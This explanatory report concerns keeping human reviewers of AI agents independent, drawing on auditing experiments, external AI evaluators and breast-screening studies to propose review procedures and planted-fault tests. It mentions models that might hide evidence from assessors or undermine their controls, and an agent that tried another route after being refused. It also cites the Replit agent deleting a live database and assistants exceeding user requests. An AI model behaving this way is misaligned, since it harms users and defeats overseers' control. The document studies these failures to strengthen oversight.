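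The system already had safeguards. An audit firm could check the same factory for at most three years in a row, an audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's licence. Yet the price of many audits was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them all. The reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. When other engineers measured the same pollutants at the same factories, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

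The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly selected half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements without warning. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of a recheck.
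4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the new system, auditors falsely reported that a factory had met the standard about 6% of the time, down from 29%. The factories also polluted less, probably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The most polluting factories reduced their emissions the most.

The auditors' readings moved closer to those of the independent engineers, which shows that their reporting became more honest. Cleaner factories could also explain some of the fall in false reports, since an auditor can't falsely report compliance for a factory that complies.

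The experiment tested the four parts only as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment of auditors might achieve little if nobody rechecked their work, and rechecks might not help much if the factory could still dismiss an honest auditor. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy payments helped by themselves, but it does not come from the experiment's randomization. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

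The results support the remedy that Moore and colleagues recommend, since removing the factory's power over its auditor was one of the changes made. They fit less well with the idea that bias is mainly unconscious. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories under the new one. Auditors almost certainly know when they have skipped a measurement. Unconscious bias may matter more where the evidence is open to interpretation, as in the accounting cases.

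The failure of the old safeguards also shows that changing auditors has limits. If a factory has to replace its auditor after three years but can choose the next one, the new firm has the same reason to please it.

### Where the comparison with AI review breaks down

An audit firm usually has many clients and can survive losing one. A person who reviews an AI system usually works for the organisation that runs it, so that organisation sets her workload, writes her appraisal and pays her entire salary.

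However, her employer often has better reasons than an audited company's managers to want an honest check. Enron's managers gained from accounts that misled investors, while the shop gains nothing from deleting its own customers' records. The comparison with auditing is closer when outsiders are harmed, as when an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a patient's care.

Auditors and reviewers also make different kinds of decision. An auditor forms an opinion on a whole year's accounts, can demand documents, and can ask the managers to correct a figure before signing. The engineer has a few minutes to approve or reject one command, and may be unable to undo it. But per-action approval produces many more decisions to learn from. With sixty requests a day and one flaw in fifty, she will face about 300 flaws in a working year, enough to measure how many she misses if somebody later identifies them.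 An audit failure may take years to discover, and each auditor has few of them.

Engineers who review AI agents also differ from financial auditors in the tools they use. An engineer who checks an agent's work with a tool that runs on the same model is like an auditor who asks a company's chief accountant to check figures the accountant prepared.

The remedies from auditing mainly make checkers more willing to report what they find. That was enough in Gujarat, because any honest technician with working equipment could measure the pollution. Choosing a reviewer at random and paying her from a central fund would not help the shop if every engineer on its list identified customers by email address. The remedies could still protect an engineer who suspects a problem, if the shop adapts them to daily review.

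### METR at Anthropic

Outside assessors at AI companies resemble auditors more closely than the engineer does. They examine how a company tests and monitors its models and whether the evidence supports its safety claims, rather than approving individual actions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic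 cannot veto their reports but can require redactions.

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found that Anthropic's own evidence did not establish it. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

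An assessor that only wanted to please the company would probably have left out such criticisms. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times. METR may have agreed because the conclusion was right, but as with a reviewer's approval rate, agreement alone cannot show whether it would have objected to a wrong one.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Auditors call this a familiarity threat, and Gyges argues that METR might have to step aside if the rules for accountants applied. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted.

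This is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. It is a weaker reason to reject METR's findings. People who understand these models well enough to assess them often know people who build them, so excluding everyone with such ties might leave less competent assessors. METR also disclosed the ties, so readers can take them into account.

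### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within it. The safety organisation Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six people will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models.

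The terms differ even between assessors at the same company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", for six people | Limited to an agreed scope, for six people over four months | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
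| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it could not assess | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the new programme falls far short of that. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do, but agrees that the programme does not fulfil the promise.

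Limited access matters because the company decides where the assessors look. An auditor who could examine only the branches a bank selected would learn little about the others. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce employees who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but the power to reject employees could discourage an assessor from sending its most critical people.

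### Who pays the assessors

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a place to work. Transluce still has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details. Access to unreleased models may also be as valuable to a research organisation as a fee, and OpenAI can decline to offer it again.

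Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. The central fund in Gujarat worked roughly this way, but the factories there also lost the power to choose their auditors. If AI companies paid into a common fund but each still picked its own assessor, they would be adopting only part of that experiment.

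Moore and colleagues noted that the big audit firms are large enough to survive the loss of one client, but that an individual partner's career can depend on one. Accenture is also large enough to survive the loss of one contract, but the people there who manage the Anthropic account may have more reason to keep it than the firm does.

Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug a training run. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. If Goodfire later assessed the safety of a model it had helped correct, it would face the self-review threat. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it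 assesses has an interest in staying on good terms with that company.

OpenAI's rules for its assessors also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. In auditing, a cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Such a rule would have limited the movement of staff between Andersen and Enron.

### What redactions leave for the reader

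In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the earlier exercise with four companies, METR had reported that no company's redactions affected anything important to METR's conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

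Financial auditors do not publish all their evidence, and investors accept this partly because an audit opinion has a fixed meaning. The auditor has used established methods to check the accounts against public rules, and a board can inspect the work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI safety has no equivalent. Companies do not make standardised claims that an assessor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. When METR withholds evidence, readers have to trust its judgement on a question that experts do not yet know how to answer reliably. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions.

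Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution. Developers would state specific safety claims, and assessors would try to verify or disprove them and report the results publicly. Apollo's own work at OpenAI follows this pattern. One of the claims is that training did not reward models for undermining their controls. A clear claim lets readers know what the assessor agreed or disagreed with, even if they cannot see all the evidence. Developers may still choose claims they expect assessors to verify, so assessors need to be able to propose others.

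Apollo also warns that assessments will achieve little if companies ignore the findings. An example from auditing is Andersen's standards group, which was overruled. Under the OpenAI agreement, Transluce's full, unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. The committee resembles the independent directors who oversee an audit under Sarbanes-Oxley, although no law requires OpenAI to have it hear disputes.

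Under a further rule, which Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees say in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Similarly, when a company restricts auditors' work, the auditors issue a "qualified" opinion that tells investors about the restriction. The rule on employees' statements protects OpenAI against rumours, but an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

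Companies also have some influence through the timing of publication. In principles published in September, OpenAI asks assessors to allow time for fixing problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but a long delay could make a report useless if it is about whether a model is safe to release.

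### Whose models the assessors use

Six people cannot read all the records that a large training run produces, so they will probably want AI tools. An assessor who works inside an AI company can easily end up using that company's own models. METR's staff at Anthropic have access to Anthropic's internal AI tools. OpenAI is providing Apollo with tools and computing power for independent tests. Transluce may bring some of its own tools, and Goodfire works with its own platform.

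Suppose an assessor asked a Claude model to search thousands of records for signs that Claude had misbehaved. The model could easily miss behaviour it would consider normal. The risk is greater if the assessor wants to know whether a model secretly works against its developers. Such a model might also hide the evidence it found, so the assessor would be relying on the honesty that the test was supposed to establish.

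A model from another company would avoid the second problem unless both models had the same hidden aims, though it might still overlook some of the same things. The assessor may also be unable to use it on confidential records, since the company would have to send them to a competitor. An openly available model running on the assessor's own computers would solve that, but such models are usually less capable.

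Assessors who have no good alternative to the company's model can still test it before they rely on it. They could plant examples of misbehaviour in the records, count how many the model finds, and read a random sample of the records it classified as harmless. If their report gave these results and named the models they used, readers could judge how independent the search was.

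## Procedures that keep reviewers independent, and how to test them

The shop can measure its reviewers' independence by planting faults among the requests they are asked to approve. To protect that independence, it also needs procedures that address the different ways reviewers lose it.

| Procedure | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-first procedure | The AI's answer swaying the reviewer | A few minutes per request |
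| Blind second reviewer | The AI's answer or a colleague's swaying the reviewer | Twice the reviewing time, plus time to settle disagreements |
| Random assignment | A project team choosing a lenient reviewer, or reviewers choosing their cases | Reviewers know less about each project |
| Unannounced rechecks | Careless or pressured decisions | Expert time, spent mostly on sound decisions |
| Scheduled unaided work | Loss of skill | Slower work during those hours |
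| Outside reporting line | Managers who want approvals | Slower answers and less contact with developers |
| Protection for refusals | Refusing costing the reviewer more than approving | Some sound commands wait longer |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

When an agent asks for approval, a judge-first procedure needs two steps. The control software could first show the reviewer only the developer's request to remove duplicate customers, and ask how she would recognise a duplicate. It would then show her the command without the agent's explanation or test results, and she would enter "approve", "refuse" or "unsure". She would see the explanation only after answering. She could then change her answer, but the log would keep both answers.

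Keeping both answers makes the AI's influence measurable. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers classified images and saw an AI's recommendation only after making a first choice. Without that first choice, the researchers could not have told whether a worker who agreed with the AI had followed it or reached the same answer alone. If the engineer often switched from "refuse" to "approve" after reading explanations, the shop could check how many of those switches were mistakes.

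There is some evidence that the order matters. In a preregistered experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a suggested number either before or after the background information and then made their own estimate. On a scale where 0 means the estimate equals the suggestion and 1 means it is as far from the suggestion as the true value is, the average was 0.51 when the suggestion came first and 0.68 when it came after the background. Showing the suggestion later therefore reduced its influence but did not eliminate it. Participants did not record a judgement before seeing the suggestion, so the experiment tests only half of the procedure.

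A reviewer's final answer is not independent of the AI even if the first one was. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' final estimates were on average about halfway between their own unaided estimates and the AI's, and the AI's influence seemed stronger under time pressure. An organisation that wants an independent opinion should use the reviewer's first answer.

Ghanem hypothesizes that reviewers have a higher coincident-failure ratio when they see the AI's verdict before judging, but leaves this for others to test. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation of a document before they see the AI's, but does not test its effect on reviewers. In the auditing experiment, working out the figures first made no detectable difference.

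The procedure can fail if the engineer shares the agent's blind spot, types "fine" just to unlock the next screen, or has already read the agent's explanation in a chat channel. If the extra steps take three minutes per request, sixty requests would add three hours to her day, so the procedure is practical only for risky commands.

### Experiments on making people think first

"Cognitive forcing functions" are designs that discourage people from accepting an AI's answer too quickly. Some make people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, while others delay the AI's answer or ask a question about it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these designs reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the AI's answer, though people still followed some wrong answers that they would have avoided without AI. The designs most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and people tended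 to find the more effective designs less acceptable. A review of later research, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), also lists forcing designs and second opinions among the measures that have helped.

According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan. For each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, 214 participants read a plan and a draft that an AI had produced. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group then had to name an assumption behind a step, a second considered what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked a button. Everyone then wrote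 feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted errors.

According to the paper's abstract, the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group asked that question accepted significantly fewer faulty plans than the "what if" group, but no group did significantly better than the people who just clicked the button. In a second analysis, which adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the assumptions group had less than half the button group's odds of giving accurate feedback. Since the two analyses point in opposite directions, the experiment gives an employer no good reason to add either question. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so asking reviewers which design they like would not show which one works better.

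These participants answered the questions after seeing the AI's work. The result is therefore evidence against adding a question at the end of a review, but we can infer little from it about whether to hide the AI's answer at first.

### A second reviewer who sees no earlier verdict

The shop could send the same command to two reviewers without showing them the agent's explanation or each other's answers. If they disagree, a third person decides.

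Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where two readers often check each mammogram. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers. The second readers, who could not see the first readers' decisions, found another 82 but had to recall 612 more women for tests.

That study shows what a second reader adds, but not whether hiding the first decision matters. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using data on 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. Screening centres that hid the first decision did not clearly find more cancers. The centres chose for themselves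 whether to hide it, so other differences between them may have affected the results. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83% of cancers with hidden decisions and 76% with visible ones.

In the English data, second readers tended to follow a colleague who had found something suspicious, but not one who had found nothing. When the first reader had found nothing suspicious, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. The study found no sign that second readers relaxed after a colleague's approval, which is the effect that would worry the shop most.

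If a second reviewer has to see an earlier verdict, it may help to say where it came from. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists check mammograms already marked by either an AI or a colleague, and randomly chose whether to tell them which. The radiologists corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they did not. But in the experiment on labelling conversations, naming AI as the source did little to protect people.

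Independent reviewers disagree more, and disagreements take time. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* that a pair of readers in Scotland with weak agreement would send 36 more cases per thousand to a third reader than a pair with strong agreement. Second readers there could choose to look at the first opinion, and they agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves, though the data did not show who had looked. The shop's software should therefore hide the first answer until the second reviewer has submitted hers.

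A third person can correct an error only if the first two disagree about it, so the second reviewer should have different blind spots from the first, as the former support worker does.

### Random assignment and unannounced rechecks

A project team that can choose its reviewer has a reason to choose someone quick and agreeable. To prevent this, control software can draw a name at random from a list of qualified people. Random assignment also gives every reviewer a similar mix of easy and hard requests, which makes their results comparable. Without it, such comparisons can mislead. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, so the researchers had to change their analysis.

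Random assignment offers less protection if the agent can resubmit a command. If half the people on the list would approve a particular flawed command, and each attempt goes to a newly drawn reviewer, the chance of approval within three attempts is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several permission requests, after which the agent continued with another approach. A revised command should therefore go back to the person who refused the original.

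In an unannounced recheck, an expert re-examines a random sample of past requests without knowing what the reviewer decided. Rechecking three of the shop's sixty daily requests, at twenty minutes each, would take an hour of expert time a day. Rechecks were among the changes that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest, but nobody knows how much they contributed. The shop should recheck refusals as well as approvals, or reviewers will learn that refusing is always safe.

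*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording, for randomly selected AI outputs, whether and how a person reviewed them, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defects were, and how long the defects took to surface. With such records, the shop could see whether commands that reviewers checked with an AI tool later caused more trouble than others. Someone who rechecks a command with the same blind spot as the reviewer will miss the same mistake.

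### Practice, reporting lines and refusals

To keep their skills, the shop's engineers could spend a few hours a week writing and checking database commands without AI. Ghanem recommends scheduling such practice and measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided. There is little evidence that such practice works. The Polish doctors already worked without the AI aid on some days, and on those days they found fewer growths than before they started using it. So unaided days may not be enough, particularly if people fill them with easy work.

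A separate reporting line reduces pressure from managers who want approvals. Someone who is not responsible for the agent's success, such as the head of data protection, would set the engineer's workload and write her appraisal. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mostly from auditing. A separate reporting line fails if both managers report to a director who wants the clean-up finished by Friday.

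The shop could protect refusals by counting them as completed requests, asking for equally detailed reasons for approvals and refusals, and stopping the project team from overruling the engineer. In the earlier model of her incentives, equal paperwork and tracing every harmful approval back to her would together lower the chance of harm at which she refuses from 54% to 10%. No experiment seems to have tested such rules on people who review AI agents. The rules could also protect a reviewer who refuses everything, which is another reason to recheck refusals.

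### What refusal rates can prove

Suppose an agent proposed 10,000 actions, of which 200 were faulty, and the reviewers refused ten. They caught at most ten of the 200 faulty actions, or 5%. They may have caught none, because all ten refused actions could have been sound.

A low refusal rate can therefore show that review is failing, but a higher refusal rate cannot show that review works, for the same reason that an approval rate alone cannot.

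The shop would first have to estimate how many actions were faulty by having experts examine a random sample. If they examined 500 and found ten faulty, the best estimate for all 10,000 would be 200. The 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure 95% of the time, would run from about 110 to 360. Even if only 110 actions were faulty, ten refusals would mean the reviewers caught at most 9% of them.

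Asking reviewers how sure they are can't replace testing whether they catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects (faults with no visible symptom). People who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted faults

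If the shop plants the faults, it knows how many there were and can calculate a catch rate. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 has a rate of 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. Halving the width of that interval would take roughly four times as many faults. If the shop planted one fault in every 200 requests and the reviewer handled sixty requests a day, the first 50 faults would take about 167 working days. Pooling several reviewers' results would be faster, but could hide a reviewer who catches nothing.

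Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, point to precedents in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they do not know, or face penalties. AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors similarly, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command tested hired users of its coding agent, not these reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

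*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a paper on AI in science, describes how to plant a fault by establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and introducing one known error. The shop could take an old command its experts have verified and remove the condition that protects customers with open orders. The control software must then block the command even if the reviewer approves it.

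### Estimating the coincident-failure ratio

The ratio compares how often reviewers miss the agent's own flaws with how often they miss planted ones. To find the agent's own flaws, experts can examine a random sample of its past proposals. Reviewers who have never seen the flawed proposals would then judge them, mixed with planted faults and sound commands. The shop should not use only the agent's flaws that are already known, because these include all the flaws reviewers caught but leave out many they missed, which would make the miss rate look too low.

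The planted faults should be about as difficult to find as the agent's flaws, because easy ones inflate the ratio. To match them, the shop could have people from other backgrounds review both sets, then adjust the planted faults until this panel misses both kinds equally often. But matching hides part of the problem, because reviewers miss the agent's flaws partly because those flaws occur in hard cases. The shop should therefore also report the plain miss rate on the agent's flaws.

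To separate the agent's influence from shared blind spots, the shop needs a group that never sees the agent's explanations. These results are invented, and assume that the shop assigned reviewers to the two groups at random and gave every planted fault a plausible explanation too:

| Reviewers | Agent's flaws missed | Planted faults missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the explanations | 27 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 1.8 |
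| Never saw them | 18 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 1.8 |

The explanations made reviewers worse at finding both kinds of fault, so the ratio did not change. Only the comparison between groups shows that reviewers missed nine more of the agent's flaws when they saw the explanations. Hiding the explanations would let reviewers catch those nine. The ratio of 1.8 in the second row suggests that the reviewers already had a blind spot, and the shop needs different reviewers to correct for it.

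Fifty faults of each kind are too few to rule out independence, because the 95% interval for the ratio in the second row runs from about 0.9 to 3.5, which includes 1, the value for independence. With 200 of each and the same miss rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.3 to 2.5. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever a model changes, so a team that updates its agent every few months may never collect enough faults from live work between updates. It would then have to test reviewers in dedicated sessions, where they know they are being observed.

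### How reviewers learn to spot planted faults

Reviewers who recognise planted faults will score well without being better at catching real ones. They may notice that test requests always arrive on the first Monday of the month, that no developer seems to be waiting for the answer, or that the customer numbers do not exist. If the shop congratulates the engineer each time she catches a planted fault, she gradually learns what they look like. Reviewers also tell each other about the faults they find, so a planted fault that works once may not work again.

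The shop can make planted requests harder to recognize by creating them from genuine requests, using the name of a developer who has agreed to take part, varying the timing and retiring old faults. Ghanem advises treating the test set as sensitive and rotating it. The shop can also check for leaks by asking reviewers after a few months to guess which requests were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the catch rate is unreliable.

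Even well-disguised tests have side effects. Once reviewers know that tests happen, they may read everything more carefully, but this benefit lasts only as long as the tests do. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A reviewer might also approve a shocking command, assuming it is a test and cannot do any harm.

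### A design for the shop's database

For commands that delete or merge customer records, the shop could combine the procedures like this:

1. The agent may only hide records, and the control software deletes them after 60 days if nobody has complained.
2. The software draws two reviewers at random, one from the database engineers and one from people who have worked in customer support. Neither reports to the project lead or wrote the documentation that the agent used.
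3. Each reviewer sees the developer's request and writes down how to recognise a duplicate.
4. Each then sees the command, a plain statement of what it would do, and a list of paired accounts with different first names. An ordinary database query produces the list.
5. Each enters "approve", "refuse" or "unsure" before seeing the agent's explanation or the other reviewer's answer.
6. If both still approve after reading the explanation, the command runs. Otherwise, the person responsible for the rule on duplicates decides and gives reasons.
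7. The shop plants a fault in about one request in 200 and rechecks a random sample of decisions each week.

The plain statement in the fourth step matters because commands can be hard to interpret. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users allowed every action automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to their files.

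With this design, the engineer might still write "same email address" and approve. But the former support worker would probably ask about families, and the disagreement would go to someone who can change the rule. If each review took half an hour, the two reviews would take an hour of staff time, not counting any dispute. The shop can spare that for a few deletions a day, but not for sixty requests. If small deletions were exempt, the agent could avoid the procedure by splitting a large deletion into many small ones, so the software would have to count the records affected across commands.

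### Approving everything or examining a sample

For its remaining requests, the shop must choose between a quick look at each one and a close look at some. In an eight-hour day, the engineer can spend eight minutes on each of 60 requests, or half an hour on each of 16, which is 27% of them. If she catches 90% of the flaws in the requests she examines closely, she will find about 24% of all flaws by examining a random sample of 16. Sampling is therefore better only if she would catch less than 24% in eight-minute reviews.

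Ghanem predicts that once volume is high, reviewing a sample will find more than requiring approval for everything, and would abandon the claim if approval kept its catch rate as volume rose. The prediction is plausible, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands overall but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, a reviewer who catches 60% in eight minutes should keep looking at everything.

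Fewer prompts do not by themselves make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. A second group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the seven. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked about. The study took about 11 minutes, too short to show what happens when people tire, and Yan did not test having people review a sample of actions afterward.

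If an AI monitor chooses which requests people review, people will never see the flaws that the monitor misses. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of these after further automated filtering. The shop could mostly review the kinds of request that look risky, but it should also pick some at random from everything the agent does.

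Later review also finds a flaw only after the action has taken effect. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people must assess an agent's actions while it works, because its errors can be costly or irreversible and checking only the results does not reliably reveal them. Even quick detection may not be enough. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

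For Ghanem, the most important consideration is whether the organisation can undo the action, and how quickly. After the Replit agent deleted a live database in 2025, its owner got the data back from a snapshot. At the shop, these actions should wait for a person's approval:

- deleting live data, unless the shop has tested that it can restore it
- sending money that it could not recover
- sending messages to customers or publishing private information
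- changing passwords, permissions or security settings
- changing the agent's own limits, or the logs and monitors that record its behaviour

The agent could run queries on a test copy, draft messages or add labels to records without waiting, and the shop would examine a sample later. Some actions, such as blocking a login that looks like an attack, are too urgent for either approach. A person can set limits on these in advance, for example by letting the agent block an account but having the block expire after an hour unless somebody renews it.
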